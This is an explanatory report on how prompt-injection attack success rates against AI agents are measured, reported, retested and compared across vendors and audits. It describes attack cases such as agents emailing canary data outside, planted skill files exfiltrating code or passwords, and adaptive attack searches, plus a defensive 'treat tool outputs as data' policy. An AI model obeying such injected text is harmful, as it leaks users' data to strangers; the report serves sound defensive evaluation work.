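effective number of runs = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number per scenario, and ρ measures the similarity of results within a scenario, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With a ρ of 0.5, the 150 runs count as about 19 independent runs. Scenarios can also resemble one another because they share an injected text or a page design. A single language model generated all the pages in the Atlas runs, so the interval of 58% to 73% is probably too narrow for websites in general.

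An unannounced update during a test can make the overall success rate wrong for both versions of the product. Suppose the supplier attack succeeds in 6 of the first 25 runs and in none of the next 25. The overall rate is still 12%, but the product's rate may have dropped from 24% to nearly zero. If nothing had changed, there would be only about a 1% chance of all six successes falling in the first half. That is a good reason to investigate, although a tester who tries many places to split the runs will eventually find a suspicious split by chance.

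A tester who compares two settings should alternate between them, because if all the runs of one setting come first, the effect of a product update could be mistaken for the effect of the setting. Repeating a fixed reference case at the start and end of each day also helps, since a sudden change in its results suggests that the product has changed, even if the version number hasn't. The reference case needs several runs each time, because a single failure of an attack that usually works is weak evidence of a change.

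The test environment can also change. In Saban's study, the correct balance on a simulated banking site changed partway through the experiment. The only two apparent successes in 158 runs were on that task. Saban excluded all of the task's runs, which left 0 successes in 140. The exclusion is reasonable because the scoring relied on an outdated answer, but it lowers the upper limit on the success rate from 4.5% to 2.6%. Readers can judge the exclusion only because Saban reports both counts.

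If an agent keeps memory between sessions, one success can look like several. For example, if the injected text from run 20 also causes the leaks in runs 21 to 25, counting six independent successes would make the interval too narrow. Clustered successes are a warning sign of this problem. A tester who can't clear the memory needs a new account for each run.

Stopping at the first success biases the rate too. A tester who succeeds on the fourth attempt and stops might report one success in four, or 25%. If many testers stopped at their first success with an attack that works 10% of the time, their reported rates would average 26%.

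Pooling tests that stop at the first success can also understate the success rate. Suppose an attack always succeeds in one scenario and never in another, and the tester makes up to ten attempts at each. The first test ends after one attempt and the second uses all ten, so the pooled rate is 1 in 11, or 9%, although the average success rate across the two scenarios is 50%. Stopping early doesn't affect the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, because later attempts couldn't change that result. To estimate the rate per attempt, the tester should fix the number of attempts in advance and complete them all.

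### What a report should state

Shaw's test program saves the model, the defence, the exact test set, the software versions and the time for every batch of runs, together with each tool call and its result. A customer testing a hosted product can't record all of that, but any report of an attack success rate should state at least:

- the product, plan, settings and visible version, with the times of the first and last runs;
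- what counts as a success and what counts as one trial;
- how many attempts the attacker had in each trial, and whether later attempts used what earlier ones had revealed;
- the number of successes and trials for each attack goal and surface, as well as any pooled rate;
- how many different injected texts, user requests and accounts the runs used;
- the confidence interval, the method behind it, and any reason to think that the runs were related;
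- the planned number of runs, the rule for stopping, every excluded run with the reason, and any sign that the product changed;
- the results of the clean runs.

The main result of the original supplier-list test could read: "The agent emailed the canary to the outside mailbox in 6 of 50 runs (12%; 95% Wilson interval 5.6% to 23.8%). Each run was one attempt in a new account, with the same injected text and user request. We fixed the number of runs in advance and excluded none. The agent sent no such email in 50 clean runs, which we alternated with the attacks over two days."

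## Whether a result holds for another version, surface or product

A result such as 6 leaks in 50 runs describes one product on one surface over a couple of days. Readers usually want to know more, for example whether the next version will leak too, whether email is as risky as shared documents, or whether a rival product with the same model would do better. In June 2026, Saban published one of the few direct tests of whether such results generalize, using the same two models on two surfaces.

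### The same models in a browser and with skill files

In the browser tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did tasks such as filling in a leave request on simulated websites that contained injected text. All the attacks were hand-written. In 40 of the runs, they imitated techniques from four recent papers, and Saban worded them from the papers' descriptions. The paper's main result is that no attack succeeded in any of the 140 runs.

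The 140 runs include four clean ones, because one batch has 36 runs without the faulty banking task but only 32 attacks. That leaves at most 136 attacks, 80 on Sonnet 4.6 and 56 on GPT-5.4. The exact upper limits on the success rate are 4.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and 6.4% for GPT-5.4, compared with 2.6% for the pooled result. GPT-5.4 also ran out of steps in all ten of its runs on one email task, so those runs are weaker evidence of resistance.

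The second surface was the skill file, a document of instructions and commands that a developer installs to teach a coding agent how to do a job. The developer made an ordinary request, such as to save and upload recent changes, while a planted skill file was designed to make the agent send out the project's code or passwords. The strongest attack succeeded in every run on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79% of runs on GPT-5.4.

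Saban infers that a model's resistance depends on the surface and writes that only the surface changed, but several other things changed with it.

| | Browser | Skill files |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 80 | 40 of 40 with one method, 0 of 80 with two others |
| Successes on GPT-5.4 | 0 of 56 | 79 of 100 with the strongest method, 148 of 240 with five others |
| Where the injected text was | On a page the agent was using | In instructions the user had installed |
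| Attack goals | Varied, from stopping the task early to typing private data into a form | Sending out code or passwords |
| Who decided on success | A program that looked for canaries and forbidden actions | A judge model that read the transcript |

The change of judge probably matters least. The judge model's verdicts were right at least 90% of the time in a small sample checked by hand, and an error rate that low can't turn 0% into 100%. The browser program could also detect successful attacks, since it had recorded them in 6% to 7% of simpler tests on two older models.

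The choice of attack matters much more. Of the three skill-file methods tested on Sonnet 4.6, one succeeded in every run and two never worked, including the one that worked best on GPT-5.4. That gap is as wide as the one between the two surfaces. The GPT-5.4 results support Saban's inference better, because the five weaker methods still succeeded in 62% of runs. But Saban released 54 numbered skill-file methods and reports results for only three on Sonnet 4.6 and six on GPT-5.4, describing them as representative. If the numbers mark successive revisions, Saban refined the skill files far more than the browser attacks.

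A skill file also has more authority than a web page, because a developer installs it for the agent to follow. Saban replies that in both cases an honest user makes a request and a stranger tries to override it with injected text, and that if the surfaces are so different, testers have more reason to report them separately. That is a good argument for separate reporting, but it doesn't support Saban's explanation for the gap, that developers have trained their models harder against browser attacks. To test that explanation, testers would have to put the same injected text, with the same goal, in a web page and a skill file, and score both in the same way.

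Other results suggest that "browser" is too broad a category. In the SOPBench tests, also from June 2026, Perplexity's Comet browser leaked private data in 92 of 150 runs with Sonnet 4.6 as its model. Those attacks were hand-written too, but SOPBench matched each attack goal to the data the user had just been handling, which may account for much of the difference. Saban also ran 50 tests with public pages from VPI-Bench, an earlier set of attacks on agents that read screenshots. The two models began to follow instructions in pop-ups in 1 of 30 runs, and instructions in emails and chat messages in 5 of 20. Login pages stopped nearly all of these attempts before any data could leave. Even so, a company whose agent reads customers' emails shouldn't rely on a rate that comes mostly from leave forms and shopping pages.

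### From a model to a product, and back

Saban ran both models through their APIs in custom software, so the results aren't measurements of Claude for Chrome or ChatGPT Atlas. Saban argues that the resistance lies in the models. Sonnet 4.6 withstood the attacks in 24 runs with four different system prompts, one of which told it to follow any notices on the page. But each prompt had only about six runs, and six failed attacks in a row are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 46%. A filter on the vendor's servers could also have produced the same result.

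Even if a model resists prompt injection well by itself, a product built on it can be much weaker. The developer may label strangers' messages as the user's, as OpenClaw did with group chats, or let the agent carry data from one site to another, as Comet did.

A product may also do well in a test for reasons that have little to do with its model. Suppose the supplier-list agent never leaks data because an administrator has blocked email to outside addresses. Another company that builds an agent on the same model, but without that block, learns almost nothing from the test.

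It is also risky to infer how an agent behaves from how well its model recognises attacks. A vendor may truthfully advertise that its model detects most injections even if its agent follows many of them. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models whether a web page contained an injection and, in a separate run, had each model carry out a user's task on the same page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the other run. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0%.

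Results can differ even between two tests in the same paper. In the second test, on a sample of 1,024 tasks from the same collection, unchanged injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 2.05% of cases, about a tenth of the rate at which it had flagged and followed them in the first. The first test used a judge model to decide whether the agent had followed the injection, while the second used a fixed check that required the agent to achieve a specific goal. The set-ups differed in other ways too, so the scoring may explain only part of the gap.

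### What page conversion does to injected text

Results don't carry over between products partly because agents read the same page in different forms. Some receive the page's code (HTML), and others a screenshot. Some products convert the page to Markdown, plain text with simple formatting marks. Others use the accessibility tree, a list of page elements that browsers produce for screen readers. A conversion can remove or alter the injected text before it reaches the model. For example, a comment in the page's code won't appear in a screenshot.

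A tester who plants text in such a comment and sees no effect may have learned only about the converter, not the model. The result can also stop holding without warning, because if the vendor changes the converter, the injected text may start to reach the model even though the model and the page are the same.

*BrowseSafe++* makes it possible to compare these forms. It contains 38,675 attacked pages, each paired with a clean copy. In 32,187 of them, the injection comes from a live web page that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the wording of each injection and rewrote the page around it to remove private information. Several of them work for Perplexity, which makes Comet.

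For a fair comparison, Chen and colleagues kept only pages whose injection appeared in all four forms. If an injection was missing from one form, they moved it to another part of the page and tried again, up to three times. They still excluded about 30% of the pages from live sites at this stage. They dropped some of those because the clean copies looked suspicious, so the figure doesn't measure how often conversion destroys an injection. Because some injections were moved, the collection represents real attackers' wording better than their choice of position.

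The form of the page affected detection even when the whole injection was present. In Markdown, models' detection rates dropped by 14 to 16 percentage points for three kinds of attack, but by only 4 for a fourth. Of the attacks that one small model, GPT-OSS 20B, detected at all, it detected 18% in only one of the three text forms. A filter that a vendor has tested on HTML could therefore miss noticeably more attacks in a product that converts pages to Markdown.

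Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found 15,387 injections across the web, about 70% of them in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments, metadata and the headers that a server sends with the page. To measure how often models obey these injections, they had 13 models summarise 100 of the affected pages, presented in four forms.

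| What the model received | Obeyed the injection | Failed to produce a usable summary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the higher rate for plain text to the conversion, which removes the signs in the HTML that a passage was hidden from human readers, so the passage looks like ordinary content. The rates in the last two rows are low partly because many of those pages were too long for some of the models. The plain-text rate may also be too low, because it includes any runs in which the conversion had already removed the injection. The researchers note that they tested models on a single task, not complete agents. The order of the rows is more useful to a buyer than the rates, because it gives the buyer a reason to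 ask a vendor what form of the page its model receives.

### Old results that nobody can repeat

Results go out of date when a new model arrives, sometimes very quickly. Anthropic reports that the success rate of browser attacks fell from 49.4% on Sonnet 4.5 to 1.3% on Sonnet 4.6. Ideally, a tester would repeat an older study's attacks on the old model to check the method, then run them on the new one. Saban checked whether this was possible for six well-known studies of attacks on agents that use browsers and computers, and concluded that in four of them the target model has been retired and the attack texts have not been released.

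| Study | Target models available in April 2026 | Attack texts released | Whether others could repeat the main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | One of two, as an older model | No | Only with the program that wrote the attacks |
| WASP | No | No | No |
| TRAP | Some | No | Partly |
| RedTeamCUA | One of two, or both | No | No |
| MUZZLE | Some | No | Partly |
| Pop-up attacks | Yes, as an older model | Partly | Partly |

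The count of four doesn't fit this table well. Saban treats RL-Hammer as a fifth case, so the four appear to be WASP, TRAP, RedTeamCUA and MUZZLE. Of these, only WASP has clearly lost its target altogether. The paper's list of limitations gives both of RedTeamCUA's models as still available, and the table lists TRAP and MUZZLE as partly repeatable. A safer summary is that one of the six studies clearly has both problems, and that up to four others, including RL-Hammer, do if losing some of the target models is enough. The finding about attack texts is better supported, since none of the six released a complete set.

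This gap also limits what readers can conclude from Saban's browser result. The 40 imitations were worded differently from the original attacks and ran on newer models, so they may have failed because the attacks were weaker, the models were stronger, or both. Saban mostly blames the wording and argues that automated searches find texts that hand-written imitations can't match. But the one small automated search in the paper also failed, so the paper gives no direct evidence that better wording would have succeeded against these two models.

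*BrowseSafe++* has better evidence on this point, though for different models. Injections copied unchanged from the web succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the model. A program then revised each injection over up to 64 attempts, using feedback from the agent's behaviour, and the success rates rose to between 30.7% for Sonnet 5 and 95.4% for Kimi K2. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 0.5% to 65.2%. Some of that rise would have come from repetition alone, because the higher rates count a success on any attempt. Revised attacks succeeded less often when they had to change something, such as a file or a message. These succeeded on 7.9% of tasks with Sonnet 5 and 28.5% with GPT-5.5.

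### Whether to publish working attacks

Saban proposes that researchers release either the complete attack texts or the program that generates them. With the exact texts, other researchers can check the scoring, repeat the test on a new model and compare two defences against the same attacks. The failed imitations suggest that a prose description isn't enough. Withholding this material can hinder even cooperative researchers. Zhang and colleagues had to write a substitute for AgentVigil, whose code wasn't public, and that made it harder to judge how much their own tool added.

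Once a working injection text is published, anyone can reuse it by pasting it into a document, without technical skill. Vendors can often offer only a partial defence. Customers of a hosted agent can't protect themselves by installing an update, and people who run older agents on their own machines may never install one. Publication also makes the texts less useful for testing, because developers can train on them.

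Researchers don't always weigh the risks of publishing attacks consistently. Saban released 56 browser attack templates on the grounds that current models resist them, but acknowledged that they could work on weaker or older agents. That argument doesn't cover the skill-file methods in the same release, one of which had succeeded in all 40 runs on Sonnet 4.6. Chen and colleagues accept some risk of misuse to give defenders real examples. Their case is stronger because attackers had already put most of the examples on public pages, although a sorted collection is easier for an attacker to use than scattered web pages.

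One compromise is to publish the tasks, the scoring program and the run-by-run results immediately, and the attack texts once the vendor has made a repair or a set period has passed. Microsoft's 30-day wait after a repair is a short version of this delay. But a long delay can recreate the problem in Saban's audit, because the vendor may retire the model before the texts come out. To avoid that, a second team could receive the texts in confidence and repeat the test while the model is still available.

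The researchers can also restrict release, sharing the texts only with the vendor and with approved researchers who agree not to pass them on. This keeps the test repeatable, but somebody has to decide who qualifies, and a vendor shouldn't have that power over critics of its own product. For an audit of a hosted agent, restricted release seems the best default, because the client and the vendor need the exact texts to find and fix the flaw, while the public mainly needs the method, the counts and confirmation from a second team.

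Researchers can also run the same attacks on an open-weight model, which anyone can store indefinitely. Later researchers can then repeat the attacks on that model and compare results to check that they have rebuilt the test correctly, though those results won't show how the commercial product behaves.

### Retesting after a repair

Suppose the vendor announces that it has fixed the supplier-list flaw, and the tester repeats the original attack and finds the outside mailbox empty. The vendor may have fixed the flaw, filtered only that wording, or made an unrelated change that happens to stop the attack. A few extra runs can help distinguish these explanations.

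| What the vendor changed | Original injected text | Other texts with the same goal | The manager openly asks for the same email | Clean supplier-list task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent now resists such instructions | Fails | Fail | Works | Works |
| A filter recognises the original wording | Fails | Some may succeed | Works | Works |
| The agent can no longer email outsiders | Fails | Fail | Fails | Works |
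| The agent no longer opens the list properly | Fails | Fail | Works | Fails |

The tester should choose the other texts before the retest and not show them to the vendor until the retest is over. Even if all of these texts fail, the first explanation applies only to the texts and surfaces tested.

Vendors have good reason to filter one wording of an attack first. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes "point fixes", such as blocking text that matches a pattern, which Google can make by changing a setting, faster than it can retrain a model. Google then generates variations of the new attack, trains its defences on some and tests them on the rest. It also runs the whole product with and without the changed defence. These methods are sound, but an outsider can't switch Google's defences off to repeat the comparison.

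Retraining on many examples may not be enough either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large set of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

Several published repairs have proved incomplete. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes how Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported a flaw in Comet to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first repair two days later, but a retest the next day showed that it was incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be closed, and Brave published its account a week later. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so anyone relying on the 13 August test would have wrongly reported a successful repair.

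*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (Goodin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's fix stopped an attack on ChatGPT called ShadowLeak, but researchers then revived it with a modest change. The security firm Radware reported the second flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December (*New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, Infosecurity Magazine). For about three months, ChatGPT could have passed a test that used only the original attack text while a known variation still worked.

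A fix can also hold on one surface and leave another open. After the calendar-invitation attacks on Gemini, Google said that it had tested its fixes against numerous variations and found them robust. Paganini's *Fake Context Alignment* (2026) reports that one of the researchers behind those attacks, Or Yair, spent months looking for a way past the new defences and found one through notifications from messaging apps. Google has since mitigated this too, according to Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026). Google's statement about the calendar attacks may well have been true, but the fixes gave users little protection against the same kind of attack from a different source.

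A single blocked example is weak evidence that a vulnerability has been fixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes an example from OpenAI in which an injected instruction made its browser agent send a resignation letter in the user's name. After an update, the agent noticed the instruction and asked the user what to do. That is the right behaviour, but the example doesn't show how often the agent would repeat it or how it would handle a different injected instruction.

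Even a retest with the original text needs many runs. If the supplier attack used to work 12% of the time, it would fail five times in a row 53% of the time without any repair. It takes 24 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Some of those runs should be done weeks later, because a hosted product can change again after the vendor announces the repair.

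## Outside audits compared with companies' own tests

Few customers can run hundreds of trials themselves, so most rely on attack success rates published by others. These come from the companies that develop the models, testing firms those companies hire, and security firms with services to sell. The results can differ widely. Attacks on Beam, an open-weight model, succeeded in about 3% of its developer's tests and 73% of a security firm's.

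### What the developers report

Developers publish most of their figures in system cards, and new cards now appear every few weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews their card, which has a section on prompt injection in agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eight days later. The rates discussed here come from cards published earlier in the year.

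Anthropic's results have improved quickly. Browser attacks succeeded far less often on Sonnet 4.6 than on Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is more robust still, based partly on a new benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives later results for Opus 5. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's reading of the Fable 5 card, gives a result for coding. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark.

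OpenAI added injection results to its GPT-5.6 system card on 3 August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI's best-known figure is GPT-6 Sol's score of 97.13% for resisting indirect injection, which traces back to the system card of 7 October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, credits the figure to a blog's analysis of the card, but 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, lists it among the card's own results. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, 2.87% of attacks succeeded.

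| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Attacks on a browser agent | 1.29% (Sonnet 4.5: 49.36%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% (Opus 4.8: 2.09%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios with browser agents | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, August | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |
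| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, October | 2.87% and 4.20% |

In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what three leading developers published. Anthropic gave attack success rates for 1 to 200 attempts, and with safeguards on and off, while the other two gave neither. Google's reply to the researchers who attacked Gemini through calendar invitations also contained no rate. A security firm's ranking, discussed below, gives rates of 2.4% and 4.3% for the current Gemini 4 models.

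### Why nobody can rank the models from these figures

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77% is lower than Opus 4.8's 5.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark but higher than Opus 4.8's 2.09% on coding tasks. Either company could cite the comparison that favors its model, but the tests used different attacks on different surfaces and gave the attacker different numbers of tries.

Outside audits and companies' own tests may also count different things. If Fable 5's 0.41% is a share of attempts, the attacker averaged 0.82 successes per scenario. That average could mean a single success in each of 82% of the scenarios, or success on every attempt in 0.41% of them.

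Safeguards can also change the rate, as they did for Opus 4.6. A developer may reasonably publish the rate without safeguards, which describes the model, or the rate with them, which is closer to the product. But a reader learns nothing from comparing one kind of rate with the other.

The choice of attacker can also favour one company. According to 鲍, OpenAI's tests used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and OpenAI says it also used this approach in training to make its models more resistant. *GPT-Red* presents the attacker as a way to find and repair flaws before release. But a model that has trained against one attacker will probably do better against it than against one that works differently. So the 97.13% is better evidence of how well OpenAI's training worked than of how GPT-6 Sol would do against somebody else's attacks.

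Outside audits and companies' own tests also differ in how much reasoning the model does. OpenAI explains in *GPT-5.6 August Updates* that it runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, because most ChatGPT use is at that setting. An office agent working through a long task may run at a higher setting, so the rate in the card may be too high or too low for that agent.

Even two cards from the same company may not be comparable, because the company can change its tests between them. Between August and October, OpenAI's figure for Sol fell from 3.77% to 2.87%, while its figure for Luna rose from 2.94% to 4.20%. Sol may have improved and Luna may have got worse. It is also possible that OpenAI made the test harder and that Sol improved by more than the figures suggest.

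Comparisons on the same benchmark with the same number of attempts are much better evidence. Opus 5 scored 2.0% against Gray Swan's attacks, a real improvement on Opus 4.8's 5.5%. Smaller gaps still mean little. Mythos 5 scored 2.6% on that benchmark and Fable 5 scored 2.8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with extra safeguards in Fable against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so the 0.2-point gap must come from those safeguards or from chance. Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5 is 0.6 points, only three times that gap.

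Any test in an artificial setting can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. 鲍 reports that OpenAI, when testing whether models obey warnings, found that more capable models increasingly recognise tests and sometimes mistake the test's obstacles for prompt injections. A model made suspicious by an artificial setting could resist an attack there but fall for the same attack in a real mailbox.

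### Outside testing that the developer pays for

A company can get a second opinion by hiring a testing firm. Before releasing its model Beam, the American company Reflection commissioned Gray Swan to attack it with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the method in enough detail to judge it.

Gray Swan started with 85 recorded sessions of coding agents and personal assistants. In each, it picked a place where any attacker could reasonably put text of any length, and chose an attack goal that the agent could complete in one turn. It then replayed the session from that point with Beam, in its own software or in OpenClaw, using injected text written by Shade. Shade could make up to 200 attempts per scenario.

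This design is partly realistic because the sessions came from real use and a stranger could have reached each surface. But the one-turn limit excludes attacks that need several steps, where access to logs helped VeriGrey most. The replay also gives Beam a history that another model may have produced. According to the report, this can lead to unexpected behaviour, since Beam might never have opened the pages or chosen the tools in that history.

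The report also warns that Shade trained against Claude models, so it may find Claude's weak points more easily than Beam's. If so, equal rates for the two would suggest that Beam is the weaker model. The effect could be small, though. In the 2026 public contest, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models too, so training against a resistant model may produce attacks that work on many models. The size of the bias will remain unknown until Gray Swan trains a second attacker against other models and compares the two.

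Reflection reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. For indirect injection, as for cyber misuse and several other areas, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios. The first measure alone would have made Beam look well protected. Reporting both should be standard, since they can be calculated from the same runs.

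Some of Gray Swan's other tests of Beam are too small to support firm conclusions. In a benchmark on cheating, Beam fetched documentation containing a planted instruction to leak data, and it followed the instruction in 0 of 5 runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate extends up to 52%.

Commissioned tests are only partly independent. Gray Swan chose the scenarios, which matters because a developer might avoid the ones it expects to fail. But Reflection paid for the work and published it in its own report, and Gray Swan also depends on developers to help fund and design its contests. None of this suggests that the results are wrong, and Reflection published an unflattering one. But readers can't tell how many commissioned tests of other models have stayed private.

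Gray Swan held six rounds of public contests between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week bounty for injections against production agent harnesses, the software that customers' agents run in. If its counts are published, buyers should learn more from that bounty than from another test of bare models.

### Why fixed attacks make defences look better

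Reflection also ran two injection tests of its own. Both used one fixed message, written as if it came from the user and planted in a tool's output. The first had 949 cases based on AgentDojo, and the second had 560 based on a newer test, AgentDyn. Attacks on Beam succeeded in 3.1% of cases in the first test and 3.6% in the second. Reflection acknowledges in its report that five rival models did better on both.

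Reflection then added a short policy to the agent's standing instructions, telling the model to treat tool outputs as data and ignore instructions in them. Beam's rates fell to 0.3% and 0%, and it completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The policy helped weaker models even more. The rate for Inkling, another open-weight model, fell from 43.4% to 1.1% on the first test, but GPT-OSS-120B still followed the attack in 11.6% of cases on the second.

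The report warns against concluding from this that one paragraph of instructions nearly solves the problem, because the attack never changed in response to the policy. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) strongly supports this warning. In that study, most of twelve published defences let through more than 90% of attacks once the attackers adapted to them. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so developers know this problem well.

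A company has to settle on a defence before it ships the product, and attackers can then study that defence. A test with fixed attacks reverses this order, because the attacks were already public when the company designed the defence. A buyer can therefore ask a vendor whether the people who wrote the attacks knew about the defence and had time to work around it. If they didn't, a low attack success rate mostly shows that the defence stops old attacks.

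The result covers published defences, many of them research prototypes, so it doesn't mean that every product fails 90% of the time. A permission setting that blocks outside email, for example, doesn't depend on the wording of the injected text.

### A public ranking from a security firm

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* ranks 22 models by how often attacks on them succeed during office work. PromptArmor sells services for assessing the risks of AI vendors. It started with GDPval, an existing set of professional tasks, and used a program to add attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in the real world. The tasks are long, and include analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attack goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor uses fixed checks to determine whether an attack succeeded, and runs every model at medium reasoning effort.

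Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 7.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 at 10.0% each. At the high end, attacks on Grok 4.5 succeeded 91.4% of the time. The average for the first 21 models was 34.9%.

Five of the models also appear in Reflection's tests, which makes it possible to compare a developer's results with an outsider's.

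| Model | Reflection, AgentDojo cases | Reflection, AgentDyn cases | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 0.4% | 30.5% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 3.6% | 72.9% |
| Inkling | 43.4% | 45.4% | 39.0% |

Beam looks far safer than Inkling in Reflection's tests and far more vulnerable in PromptArmor's, most likely because the attacks differed. Reflection used AgentDojo's standard attack, which has been public for years, and four of these five models had probably learned to resist it. PromptArmor argues that existing benchmarks rely on simple scenarios and outdated attacks, and this table supports the point about attacks. But the tasks and surrounding software also differed, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

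Reflection benefits if Beam looks safe, and PromptArmor benefits if agents look dangerous. The first advantage PromptArmor claims for its benchmark is the highest success rates against leading models. A benchmark built for high success rates is useful for finding out what can go wrong, but it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary company would suffer an attack. PromptArmor's customers should want to know how it chose the attacks and which models it tried them on first.

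The order near the top is also uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's interval runs from 3.8% to 11.4% and Fable 5.2's from 5.8% to 14.2%, so the ranking doesn't establish which of them is safer. The published intervals are also probably too narrow. All 22 rates are consistent with 210 runs per model, which would be 42 cases with five runs each, and the intervals are about as wide as they would be for 210 independent runs. But runs of the same case tend to have similar results. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the 210 runs would provide as much information as about 70 independent runs, and Fable 5.2's interval would be roughly 3% to 17%. There would still be a clear gap between Fable 5.2 and Beam, but the results wouldn't establish the order of the first five models.

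The ranking also covers models, not finished products such as Claude Cowork.

### How much companies disclose about finished products

A buyer looking for results on a finished product will often find none. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public documents on 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent, including price, safety tests and third-party testing. They found no information for 17% of all fields and 56% of the safety fields (135 of 240). They found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents.

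Staufer and colleagues did not count the system cards that developers publish for GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which nearly all the agents run on, because those cards are not tests "of the agent itself". That is the right rule for a buyer. Anthropic's rate for browser attacks on Sonnet 4.6 was 1.29%, while Comet leaked private data in 61% of the SOPBench runs with the same model. The attacks were different, so the 47-fold difference can't be attributed to Comet alone, but a vendor that answers a question about its agent with a model's system card has left most of the question unanswered.

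The index reflects only what was public at the end of 2025, and some companies have published more since. The researchers ran no tests themselves, so an empty field can mean that a company did no testing or that it kept its results private. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, four of them with substantive comments, so companies probably chose to leave many of the gaps unfilled. A large customer can sometimes obtain test results by making them a condition of the contract.

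### How much access auditors need

People agree that outsiders should be able to test agents in some way, but they disagree about how much access those outsiders should have to the product's internals. Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for more access. They argue that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs may miss failures that ordinary queries rarely trigger, and can do little to help explain or fix the failures they find. With the weights, an auditor can calculate stronger attacks, study what happens inside the model, and retrain it to reveal behaviour that its safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have documents on how the company built and tested the system, so that they don't have to rediscover what the company already knows.

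Whether an outside audit for indirect prompt injection needs the model's weights depends on the audit's purpose. An auditor testing whether the supplier records can leave the company doesn't need them, because he or she can check whether the records reach the outside mailbox. The case for access is stronger when the auditor wants to know how bad the problem could get, because attacks that use the weights can succeed where a search without them would have been abandoned. Reporting a low rate of successful attacks after a weak search can do harm, because customers will treat it as reassurance.

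Companies have good reasons to limit outside auditors' access. Model weights are expensive to produce, and a thief needs only one copy. A description of the filters would help attackers as well as auditors. Logs can contain customers' messages, which the vendor may have promised not to share. An outsider who finds a working attack may also publish it before the company has fixed the flaw. But the risk of stolen weights arises only with white-box access, and a test account with invented records keeps customers' messages private, so neither concern is a reason to refuse a grey-box test.

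Secrecy about the filters is harder to judge. It slows attackers down, but they can still learn how a filter behaves by testing it, as adaptive attacks show. If a defence works only while its details are secret, customers should know they are relying on that secrecy. A company can share the details with an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and let the auditor publish the rates.

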